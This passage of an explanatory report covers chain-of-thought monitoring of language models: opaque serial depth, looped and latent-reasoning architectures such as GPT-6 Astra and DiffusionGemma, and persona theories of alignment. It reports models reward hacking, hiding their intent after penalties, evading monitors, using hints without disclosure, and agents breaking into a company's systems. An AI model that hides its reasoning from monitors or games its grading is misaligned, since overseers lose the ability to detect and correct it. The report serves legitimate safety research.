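The bound for latent reasoning assumes that nobody can read the vectors. If researchers could translate them reliably, they could mark each one as interpretable, and the opaque depth would fall to that of a single pass through the network. The result therefore depends heavily on which points someone marks, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability has no precise technical definition. They suggest two ways to decide which points to mark.

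One approach is to test whether a reader of the marked text can answer questions about the computation. Researchers set up a case where they already know some fact and check whether the reader can recover it. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, December 2025) includes three kinds of test like this. The reader has to work out whether the experimenters altered the prompt, which steps the model took to reach a correct answer, or whether the response has a particular property.

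The alternative is to look at what training optimised the text to do. If a model learned to write it by imitating human writing or pleasing human readers, the words probably mean roughly what a person would take them to mean. This argument weakens as training rewards other things more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judge that reasoning training has so far shaped the chain of thought less than pretraining has, but say this could change if developers scale up reasoning training a lot.

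The argument from necessity therefore needs the human-text prior as well as the text bottleneck, since a monitor would learn almost nothing from tokens with private meanings. The prior also helps the text explain the computation, which the depth measure doesn't capture. A token records one moment in a computation, and a readable record need not explain anything. Language models' reasoning often does explain, because the models learned from writing in which people explain themselves. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a text diffusion model, which produces a passage by revising all of it in repeated steps, could have a similarly low opaque depth but lose this tendency to explain.

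### A definition that developers can apply before training

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, offer a more specific standard for what to mark. They work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A point in the computation counts as "natural-language-rooted" only if it meets three conditions:

- Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point. Code, images and audio count as well as text.
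- The model can output only tokens that got their meaning from pretraining, apart from a few special markers with a known function. Adding new meaningless tokens or internal vectors breaks this condition.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data, such as an encoding of its internal activations.

They also rule out any training that sends gradients from later computation back through the tokens, since this could turn the tokens into whatever is most useful to the next pass, with no meaning that humans can read.

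This standard is strict about architecture but deliberately lenient about training. A model's score stays the same after ordinary reinforcement learning, training on another model's outputs, penalties for long reasoning or direct training on the chain of thought, even if the text ends up garbled. A developer can therefore work out the score from the design and training recipe before paying for the training run, but a low score does not show that anyone can read the reasoning. The measure checks for a text bottleneck and largely assumes that the human-text prior survives later training, so Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report the score alongside direct tests of monitoring.

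For a standard transformer with internal vectors of d values and a text of S tokens, the depth under this definition is approximately

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, d = 4,096 and S = 131,072, this gives 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. For Gemma 3 1B, a more exact calculation gives 1,954, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 4,490. The model is the same, but Sheffield and colleagues allow a gate to perform any operation on two 32-bit values, so each step does more. Depths are therefore comparable only when the same rules produced them.

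Across open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, depth has grown slowly, roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters (the weights a model uses for each token). If active parameters grow with the square root of training computation, depth grows with the eighth root of training computation. Training computation has grown about fivefold a year, which implies that depth is multiplied by 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year and doubles every three to four years. No open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. By contrast, a switch to latent reasoning with 1,000 latent steps would multiply a model's depth by 1,000.

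The measure is less reliable for small differences. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high mainly because each layer runs a long normalising routine that has no learned weights and acts on just 16 numbers. Sheffield and colleagues regard this score as a flaw in their definition. Kimi-K3 also scores high, because it uses a form of recurrence, which they find somewhat concerning, though less so than the same depth from stacked layers. Some recurrent designs, including Kimi-K3's, have an equivalent parallel calculation that is much shallower, so recurrence does not always produce the very large depths in the table above.

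Even if depth grows slowly, what models can do without writing may grow quickly, because a better-trained model can do more in the same number of steps. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra can complete a "greatly expanded" set of tasks with no chain of thought. Public evidence does not show how much of the change is due to greater depth.

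### What monitors have caught

The best-known demonstration involves reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a reasoning model had to make partly finished software pass all its tests. A second model, GPT-4o, monitored it for attempts to cheat the tests and caught far more of them when it could read the chain of thought as well as the actions. The chain of thought often contained explicit statements of intent, such as "Let's hack". During training, the reasoning model found two exploits that worked in nearly every environment, and the researchers fixed each one after noticing it.

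In their paper on the same research, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues emphasise that GPT-4o was weaker than the model it monitored. This matters for AGI because people will probably have to oversee systems more capable than any monitor they fully trust. When the researchers penalised the monitored model for reasoning that triggered the monitor, it cheated less but learned to hide its intent in most of the cheating that remained. OpenAI therefore advises developers against putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

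METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tests the argument from necessity more directly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, built on experiments in which Anthropic gave models a question along with a clue to the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Models often used the clue without mentioning it. METR suspected that the clues were so easy to use that the models had no need to write about them.

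METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that the models had failed ten times out of ten and could not realistically guess. A correct answer therefore meant that the model had used the clue. METR then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, some of which took several steps to decipher, and estimated how often each model could decipher each clue without writing anything. METR counted a clue as needing a chain of thought if the model deciphered it no more than 1% of the time without one. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

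The result depends on what counts as faithful reasoning. Under a strict standard, the model has to acknowledge that it used the clue, and models often failed to do so even with complex clues. METR's relaxed standard, which is usually the relevant one for monitoring, only requires the model to show the main steps. For example, if the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", the model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then add 7. This is a false account of where the numbers came from, but a reader can still see what the model calculated.

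METR also built a detector and gave it the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of runs in which a model used a clue and cleared 96.2% of runs without a clue. It still caught about 99% when the clue needed no written reasoning, which is evidence for propensity. One weakness is that METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get models to rely on the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

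Even this detector would raise many false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 involves misbehaviour. Out of 100,000 runs, the detector would catch 99 of the 100 bad ones but also flag about 3,800 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 39 would be genuine. That would be acceptable if an alarm just led the system to generate a new response, a use that Korbak and colleagues suggest. It would be much harder to manage if an expert had to investigate every alarm.

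### What written reasoning leaves out

METR's result might suggest that whenever a model has to write in order to reach an answer, the text will contain everything important. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, show that this is false. In one experiment they gave models patient records with 22 attributes and asked them to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They then removed one attribute, such as the patient's sex, and measured how much less often a model gave the correct diagnosis. The share of correct answers that the attribute influenced is at least

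(accuracy with the attribute − accuracy without it) / accuracy with the attribute

For example, if a model is right 50% of the time with the attribute and 40% of the time without it, the attribute influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. If the chain of thought is a good guide to what influenced the model, it should cite the attribute at least that often. To make sure the chain of thought was necessary, Bürger and colleagues used only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without it.

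In the model Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and a clinical attribute called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never cited either as a reason, yet most of their influence came through the written reasoning rather than at the end, when the model gave its answer. Bürger and colleagues tested this by adding the attribute only once the model had settled on an answer, leaving the earlier reasoning unchanged. This produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine attribute.

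This can be reconciled with METR's finding, because METR's models had to spend several steps deciphering the clue, so it showed up in the text. A patient's sex can slightly influence many steps without any of them being about it. Bürger and colleagues hypothesise that monitoring becomes reliable when a model has to devote enough consecutive steps to what the monitor is looking for. Results from the benchmark MonitorBench partly support this. According to *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), monitoring worked less well there when a cue mainly affected the final answer than when a condition shaped the reasoning along the way. However, the thyroid experiment shows that shaping the reasoning is not always enough for monitoring to work.

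Bürger and colleagues studied harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, so their percentages may not apply to dangerous behaviour in frontier models. But if the pattern holds, monitors will be much better at catching deliberate plans than slight biases. A model that plots to disable its oversight has to work out how, whereas one that slightly favours its developer's products, or is a little too harsh on research it has reason to dislike, may never need to think about it explicitly.

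A monitor also has to understand what it reads. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a jury of three OpenAI models to grade a reasoning model's analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For the main model studied, the jury's verdict matched the human label 42% of the time, whereas labelling every analysis correct would have matched 53% of the time. In one case, the jury unanimously accepted a false claim that certain characters would cause a memory overflow. Two human reviewers with the same material agreed moderately well, so the task was difficult but feasible.

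Judging whether a technical argument is sound is harder than noticing the words "Let's hack", so this jury's failure does not undermine OpenAI's result. But if a future model sabotages its work through a subtly bad argument and never states its intent, the monitor will have to judge whether the argument is sound, which the jury failed to do.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows that a monitor's success can mislead researchers about whether written reasoning helps. Their monitor correctly identified when a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer, but a simple rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well. To show that written reasoning helps, an experiment has to compare a monitor that reads it with one that does not, as OpenAI's experiment did.

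Models' propensity to write down their reasoning may also be weakening. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described this lack of control as reassuring for safety. By November 2026, Sheffield and colleagues judged that current frontier models appear to have reasonably strong control over their chains of thought. Greater control makes it riskier to rely on models' propensity to write things down, but it poses less of a threat to monitoring on tasks where they must write out their reasoning.

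### What the agenda loses without the bottleneck

Suppose an AGI can carry out long reasoning in its internal vectors. If it writes nothing, its developer will notice that the monitor has stopped working. If it writes some text alongside its hidden reasoning, the monitor will probably still catch some misbehaviour, but a clean transcript will no longer be good evidence that the system made no complicated plan. Sheffield and colleagues expect such a system to stop writing down misaligned thoughts much more easily than a model that has to reason in text.

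Removing the text bottleneck would weaken monitoring most against the dangers it currently covers best. An AI would need many dependent steps to secretly set up a copy of itself inside its developer's systems, and a model with low opaque depth has to pass many of those steps through text. Monitoring for simple misbehaviour that needs little thought would lose less, because it already depends on the model's propensity to write its reasoning down. Developers would also lose a way to spot troubling goals before a model acts on them, and to tell whether good behaviour in a test is meaningful evidence.

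Some of this work would still be useful without a written chain of thought. Systems that block or escalate suspicious actions can use warnings from any kind of monitor, and tests in which a reader tries to recover a known fact could be used to assess whatever replaces the chain of thought. But the replacements are weaker for now. OpenAI's monitor did much worse when it could see only actions. Interpretability does not yet provide as much insight as written reasoning, according to *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Sheffield and colleagues expect interpretability to be even harder on models that reason in vectors, which may pursue several lines of thought at once and use concepts that people do not have.

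The Forum recommends that, until interpretability catches up, developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning, all else equal. It calls this one consideration among many, so a company could follow the recommendation and still decide that the gains from latent reasoning outweighed the loss of written reasoning.

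## Models that reason partly outside text

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is the most important test so far of whether leading models will keep a text bottleneck. Two days earlier, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI built Astra with a technique that lets it compute for longer before writing each token. OpenAI's own tests then showed that monitors can learn substantially less from Astra's written reasoning than from that of earlier models. Many commentators blamed the technique. OpenAI denies this, and the public evidence does not settle the matter.

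### What OpenAI has confirmed

An anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development told The Information that OpenAI was using "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes this as a small but potentially significant step towards "neuralese", a nickname for reasoning in internal vectors that people cannot read. The Information also reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

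A few hours later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". He said the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence, and that OpenAI answered a request for details by referring to the same statement. Astra therefore probably uses recurrent depth, but OpenAI has not published how much. Outsiders cannot check Pachocki's comparison either, because OpenAI has never disclosed how many layers GPT-4 has.

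### How a looped transformer adds depth

A looped transformer sends each token through some of its layers several times, instead of once, before it produces the next token. Suppose a network has ten layers. Each token passes through the first two, goes round the middle six r times, and leaves through the last two:

effective layers = 2 + 6r + 2

The network has an effective depth of 10 layers with one pass through the middle, 16 with two, and 28 with four, but it stores the weights of only 10 layers in every case. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, gives the example of the open model Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs a 22-layer stack twice, giving it an effective depth of 44 layers without extra weights.

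Looping saves memory, but each extra pass takes as much computation as running the repeated layers once. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes the technique as reducing the computation needed for each prompt. Any such saving probably comes from using a smaller network or writing fewer reasoning tokens.

How hard a model is to monitor depends on how much computation happens between tokens. A 32-layer stack that runs twice allows the same length of unread computation as a 64-layer stack that runs once. The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that the looped version is slightly easier to monitor, because its repeated layers have less freedom to do different things. In the usual design, the loop starts afresh with every token, so the number of loops limits the opaque serial depth,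 which is the longest stretch of computation that nobody can read. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, Pachocki's statement would allow Astra up to 240.

A looped model could exceed its apparent limit through its cache, where a transformer stores results from earlier tokens for later ones to use. If all the loops share one cache, a new token's first loop might use what the previous token's last loop produced. A chain of computation that isn't written out could then run the whole length of the text. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* raises this concern. Whether it applies to Astra depends on design details that OpenAI has not published.

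### Why a small number of loops may not stay small

A developer cannot make an ordinary model deeper once it is finished, but may be able to run a looped model for more loops. Huginn, a research model that The Information's report compared with Astra, worked with 64 loops even though it rarely used that many in training. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, therefore objected that Pachocki's statement would still be true of a model with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low. He wanted to know whether a little extra training would let Astra use many more loops, and whether the design makes it natural to add far more in future models.

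More loops may not be worth the extra compute. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes a survey of the research, which finds that larger looped models have used fewer loops: an average of 32 in Huginn, four in Ouro and two in Loopie, the largest so far with 20 billion parameters. The survey is weak evidence because an AI model wrote it and the essay's author had not read most of the papers. All these models are also far smaller than frontier models are likely to be.

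Researchers also disagree about how much depth is dangerous. Fabien Roger has proposed that an AI still relies mainly on text if no path of more than 100,000 serial operations avoids readable tokens. Roger estimates that GPT-3 uses about 400 serial operations per token, so a similar model could loop 250 times before reaching that threshold. Geoffrey Irving considers thresholds like this far too generous. Experts on circuit complexity told Irving that a limit on depth constrains what a circuit can compute only if the limit is very low.

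Irving's objection is the stronger one for monitoring. Roger's threshold is useful for classifying designs, but a model well below it might still be able to work out something harmful without writing its reasoning down. Researchers have to test what models can do to find the depth at which unwritten reasoning becomes dangerous.

### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In each test, a monitor answers a question about what the model did. The score combines the share of positive cases that the monitor catches with the share of negative cases that it correctly clears:

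score = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80% of positive cases and clears 90% of negative ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the negative cases.

When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, it scored lower on Astra than on Sol for most reasoning lengths. Astra tends to write less, and sometimes almost nothing, which leaves out evidence the monitor needs. The gap mostly closes when Astra writes more, but it persists in two of the test settings, including one where researchers add a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifts Astra's answers, but its reasoning gives a justification that looks independent of the opinion. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pattern in their thyroid experiment.

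Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, though OpenAI attributes part of the difference to the monitor's mistakes about Sol. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse on Astra, which is the most worrying comparison because OpenAI's production system also reads both.

OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured two abilities that affect monitoring. The first is a model's control over its chain of thought, which they tested by asking it to follow an instruction about how it reasons, such as to use only lowercase letters. The second is solving problems without writing any reasoning. AISI expressed this second ability as a time horizon, which is how long humans take on problems that the model solves half the time.

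| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of thought that obey the instruction, at 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Samples that obey the instruction (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon in mathematics without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The time horizon rose by a factor of 8.6, but AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. An independent test in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* found a smaller increase. With written reasoning suppressed, Astra's horizon was about four times Sol's and seven times GPT-4's. Even this smaller increase is large for consecutive models.

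When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes evaded monitors, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide long reasoning that a task required. Astra therefore still has to write out its reasoning on hard tasks. But it can do more than Sol without writing, so fewer tasks are hard enough to require written reasoning.

### Architecture or capability

Greenblatt's first reaction to The Information's report, before Pachocki's statement and the system card, was that it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Several other critics softened their views when they learned that the increase in depth was limited. The critics had a practical reason for concern. Redwood had just investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Greenblatt said the investigation had relied heavily on the agents' written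 reasoning.

Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher who led the 2025 paper on monitorability, attributes the decline to a jump in intelligence. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’*, Korbak ruled out architectural changes as the cause but was "deeply worried" about losing a safety method with no good substitute. Korbak's evidence is that Astra gained more control over its chain of thought during reinforcement learning, and that over several generations models have become better both at controlling their chain of thought and at working without written reasoning.

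The evidence from reinforcement learning counts against a purely architectural explanation. A model's architecture normally stays the same during this training, so it cannot by itself explain a change that happens then, though it could affect what the model learns. The correlation is weaker evidence, because recurrent depth could make a model better at working without writing, and that ability might help it control what it writes.

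OpenAI is also more cautious in the system card than Korbak was in public. It is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain the change in control over the chain of thought, but it does not say the same about the whole fall in monitorability or about the longer time horizon without written reasoning, which extra depth would be most likely to affect.

The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater capability explains much but not all of the decline. Its author would have expected a model of Astra's general ability to have a time horizon of five to nine minutes without written reasoning, but the measured figure was 30.9 minutes. Earlier OpenAI research had also found that reinforcement learning reduces control over the chain of thought, but in Astra it increased it. The remaining cause may be something other than recurrence. The pretraining data may now contain many descriptions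 of how developers monitor models, or training may have put indirect pressure on the reasoning. Pachocki has similarly suggested that models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise those messages.

Pachocki's figure does not rule out depth as a large part of the explanation. Research on open models suggests that multiplying the number of layers by 1.3 doubles the time horizon without written reasoning. At that rate, an 8.6-fold increase would require about 2.3 times the depth, and a fourfold increase about 1.7 times. If "within a factor of two" means anywhere from half to double GPT-4's depth, Astra could be up to four times as deep as Sol. This check is rough because Sol's depth is unknown, the researchers are not very confident in the 1.3 figure, and repeating a layer probably helps less than adding a new one.

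A direct test would compare a model with loops to one without, both trained on the same data with the same amount of computation. If the looped model was much better at working without writing, but no better overall, architecture would be the likely cause. OpenAI could also run Astra with fewer loops, if the design allows it, and see whether the chain of thought becomes more informative. Outsiders could compare Astra with equally capable loop-free models from other developers. If those models had declined by a similar amount, Korbak's explanation would look much stronger.

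If Korbak is right, this is a bigger problem for chain-of-thought monitoring than latent-reasoning architectures are. Developers can choose not to adopt such an architecture, but they are all trying to make their models more capable, so the text bottleneck would weaken even if AGI came from language models and nobody adopted latent reasoning.

OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by late November 2026. According to system card highlights reproduced by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, it evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring will soon have little value where it matters most, but accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. The decline in monitorability therefore continued after GPT-6 Astra, but this result would help identify the cause only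 if OpenAI also disclosed whether the number of loops had changed. A further decline with the same number of loops would point to training or capability.

### DiffusionGemma: latent reasoning that people can mostly read

DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model from June 2026, looks much more threatening to the text bottleneck than Astra does if depth is the only measure. It is a text diffusion model, which begins with a "canvas" of random tokens and improves the whole canvas in up to 48 steps. Between steps it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the tokens it is considering:

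vector = sum of (probability of each token × that token's embedding)

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, the vector is 0.7 times the embedding of "cat" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "dog". The model can therefore carry several possibilities from one step to the next while the canvas shows only one.

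In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated upper bounds on the model's opaque serial depth. If nobody can read the vectors, the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times the 21,235 of the matching Gemma 4 model. If people can read them, each step counts separately and the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. The higher bound assumes the model runs all 48 steps, but it usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut that bound to about a third.

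To find out which figure is more accurate, Engels and colleagues first removed everything from the vectors except the tokens with a probability above 3% at each position. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science, so it did not need the removed information to perform well.

They then used 800 prompts from real users to check whether the remaining tokens made sense. They counted a token as readable if it matched, or was similar in meaning to, a token within ten places of the same position in the final text. Even in the earliest steps, more than 85% of the tokens met this test. Most were predictions of the final text. When the researchers instead kept the eight likeliest tokens at each position, far more were unreadable, because late in the process the model gives nearly all the probability to one token and the other seven are mostly noise.

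People may be unable to follow a model's reasoning even when its vectors are readable. Engels and colleagues asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer before the explanation. It initially favoured 9, worked through the explanation further along the canvas, and then went back and changed the answer to 8. In another task, it had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes used the 3 to calculate later numbers before replacing it, so the finished text omitted a step in the calculation. A monitor may therefore need the intermediate drafts as well as the finished text.

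DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 did about equally well on the monitorability tests that OpenAI also used. DiffusionGemma wrote shorter reasoning, which usually makes monitoring harder, but its long answers fill several canvases, and it finishes each one as ordinary text before starting the next, which probably makes monitoring easier. The comparison also provides little evidence about misconduct, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in the one available test designed to detect it.

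DiffusionGemma shows that a model can reason partly in vectors without becoming much harder to monitor. But its designers built those vectors out of token embeddings, which keeps them close to words. Engels and colleagues warn that a different design, or a large amount of reinforcement learning that rewards only outcomes, could make the vectors much more opaque. The low depth figure thus depends on the human-text prior, and developers would have to repeat the tests after any major change in training.

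### Passing vectors from one token to the next

The full-bandwidth transformer, from August 2026, changes what a model passes from one token to the next. An ordinary transformer returns only the chosen token to its first layer. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, also send back the vector that the last layer produced:

next input = (W₁ × previous top-layer vector) ⊙ σ(W₂ × embedding of the chosen token)

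W₁ and W₂ are learned tables of weights, σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The vector supplies the content, and the token controls how much of each part gets through. The model still writes ordinary text, and the extra step adds less than 1% to the computation for each token.

Wang and colleagues note that the total depth of generation is of the same order as in an ordinary model, which also runs through its layers once per token. Monitoring is affected because the computation no longer has to pass through text between tokens. A 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens could therefore have a path of up to 60,000 layers that never passes through text. The model still writes text, but that text may record much less of its reasoning.

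This design is harder to train because each input depends on the result for the previous token, and processing long texts one token at a time would be very slow. The researchers instead process the whole text in parallel several times, and each pass uses the vectors from the one before. In their main schedule, 75% of the training batches used one pass, 22% used two and 3% used three. Without the three-pass batches, the model became unstable when it reused its vectors many times.

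The new models, which had about a billion parameters and were trained on up to 400 billion tokens, matched or approached ordinary models trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens. For example, after instruction tuning, one model trained on 400 billion tokens solved 71.0% of GSM8K, a set of school math problems. An ordinary model solved 68.4% after training on the same number of tokens and 70.1% after a trillion.

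Part of this gain comes from extra computation. The average batch needed 0.75 × 1 + 0.22 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.28 passes, so training used about 28% more computation. That makes the advantage smaller than 1.5 suggests, although a developer short of data might still find the method worthwhile.

Before instruction tuning, the model often reached its answers with less written reasoning. This effect was weaker after instruction tuning or when the prompt contained worked examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that the examples, which ordinary models had produced, taught the model to write out all its reasoning again. If so, imitating written reasoning helps preserve the text bottleneck, while reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts could weaken the bottleneck.

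Models with latent chains of thought, such as Coconut, go further by feeding a vector back to the first layer in place of a token, so part of their reasoning produces no text. CODI trains a model to compress a written chain of thought into a series of vectors. According to Engels and colleagues, studies from 2025 and 2026 have had some success translating such intermediate vectors into the tokens they most resemble. When researchers altered the vectors, the models' behaviour changed as expected, which suggests that the translations had captured something the models were using. But the method depends on the vectors staying close to words, as they do in DiffusionGemma. Huginn's vectors have no such constraint, and researchers found that when the model handles numbers, its internal states sometimes trace rotating patterns that a monitor cannot read as words.

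### Proposals to disclose depth

Outsiders had to judge Astra from an anonymous leak and a short statement on social media. A week after the release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommended that AI companies regularly report the opaque serial depth of their models and that an outside body verify the figures. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including internal prototypes, so that a company could not develop a much deeper system unnoticed.

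The verifier would not need to see the architecture. Redwood Research thinks interviews with employees, combined with a way for staff to report false statements, could be enough. It also suggests that companies report a model's depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, calculated by the same method. That would fix the main weakness of Pachocki's statement, since anyone can inspect an open-weight model. Sheffield and colleagues wrote their definition of opaque serial depth to support this proposal.

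Companies would also share evidence on monitorability with outside experts, perhaps every six months, and let them run their own experiments. They would publish a policy on which architectures they consider risky and how they weigh performance against monitorability. OpenAI has no such public standard yet. It promises in the system card not to accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment generalises, but Gizmodo notes that the company does not explain how it would define that limit.

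Some people at OpenAI want more than disclosure. Korbak wants frontier developers to commit never to train a large recurrent model that people cannot monitor. Pachocki has called for mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. A company that gives up an efficient design on its own may lose ground to competitors that adopt it, and a shared rule would help with this problem.

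Depth figures alone would miss some of the danger. Redwood Research acknowledges that AI agents could exchange unreadable vectors while adding little to the measured depth. And if Korbak is right about Astra, a depth report would have given little warning of its decline. Redwood therefore also suggests comparing how much a new method improves a model's performance without written reasoning to how much it improves performance overall. A disproportionate gain without written reasoning would show that the text bottleneck was weakening, whether from extra depth or better use of the same depth.

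## Shaping a model's character through human writing

The human-text prior helps make a model's reasoning readable and also shapes how the model behaves. A network that has learned to predict medical advice, forum insults and film dialogue can continue any of them in character. Several alignment agendas build on this ability. A developer describes the character it wants an AI assistant to have, trains the model until its answers fit the description, and relies on that character to guide the model well in situations the training didn't cover.

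That last step makes the approach relevant to AGI, since nobody can write training examples for every situation an AGI will meet. In human writing, certain traits tend to appear together. For example, someone who admits small mistakes at work is also less likely to forge the accounts. If a model has learned these associations, rewarding it for a few thousand honest answers may make it more honest in general. If an AGI's behaviour comes from some other source, the same training may change only the behaviour it directly rewards.

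### From simulators to personas

In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released, the pseudonymous writer janus published the essay "Simulators". It argued that a model trained to predict text is a simulator, able to continue almost any document, and that the goals people attributed to the model belong to the characters in the text, which janus called simulacra.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, developed this idea into an account of how AI assistants work. The three work at Anthropic and claim no originality for the idea itself. Their account has four steps:

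1. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction, and predicting a story about two colleagues who want the same job requires some representation of what each one believes and wants. The network therefore learns a large stock of personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems.
2. The developer sets out text as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", and the model continues the Assistant's part. At this stage, the Assistant is one more character whose traits the model has to infer.
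3. Post-training makes some replies more likely and others less likely. Each rewarded reply works as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.
4. In a new situation, the model produces what that character would probably say or do.

In its strictest form, the third step is Bayesian updating between possible characters:

new odds = old odds × (chance that character A gives this reply / chance that character B gives it)

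Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a pretrained model in effect assigns odds of 1 to 1,000 that the Assistant is malicious rather than helpful, and that a malicious character is twice as likely as a helpful one to write any given piece of insecure code. Training on ten independent examples of such code would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, making the two characters about equally likely. A small amount of training can therefore change behaviour a lot, provided the model had already learned the character in pretraining.

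Marks and colleagues think this strict form goes too far. In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin flip. Heads meant a simple probability problem for the Assistant, and tails meant a request for a plan to poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, the pretrained version typically put the chances near 50%. Pure prediction gives no reason to expect a bias toward the result the Assistant would like, so post-training had done more than inform the model about a character.

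Goal-directed behaviour could also arise outside any character. For example, suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a lying Alice, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case the system deceives its users although neither character lies, so a developer who checked only the characters' honesty would miss the deception. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains.

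### Writing the character down

Anthropic has a constitution describing the character it wants its model to have, and OpenAI publishes a similar document called the Model Spec. Developers can use such a document in training in two ways, which rely to different degrees on the prior the model learned from human text.

Developers can use a document describing a model's intended character as a grading standard. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, then compares pairs of answers to produce a training signal. Character training applies much the same procedure to broad traits such as curiosity or open-mindedness. The grader has to understand the document, but it doesn't have to be the model in training.

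The model can also learn directly from the document. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many paraphrases of a statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote German, although they had never shown it an example of Pangolin doing so. Anthropic's constitution works partly in this way, according to Marks and colleagues. Fiction offers few AI characters who are at ease with being switched off or with existing in many copies, so the constitution provides one for post-training to elicit.

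The theory also has practical implications for developers. Suppose a company wants its assistant to keep its instructions confidential. It could train the assistant to say that it has no instructions or that it can't discuss them. Both answers protect the secret, but the false one is evidence that the Assistant is a character who lies, and the lying may spread to other subjects. It is unclear how reliably this kind of training works. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes the company's efforts to shape character as "more of an art than a science".

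### Emergent misalignment

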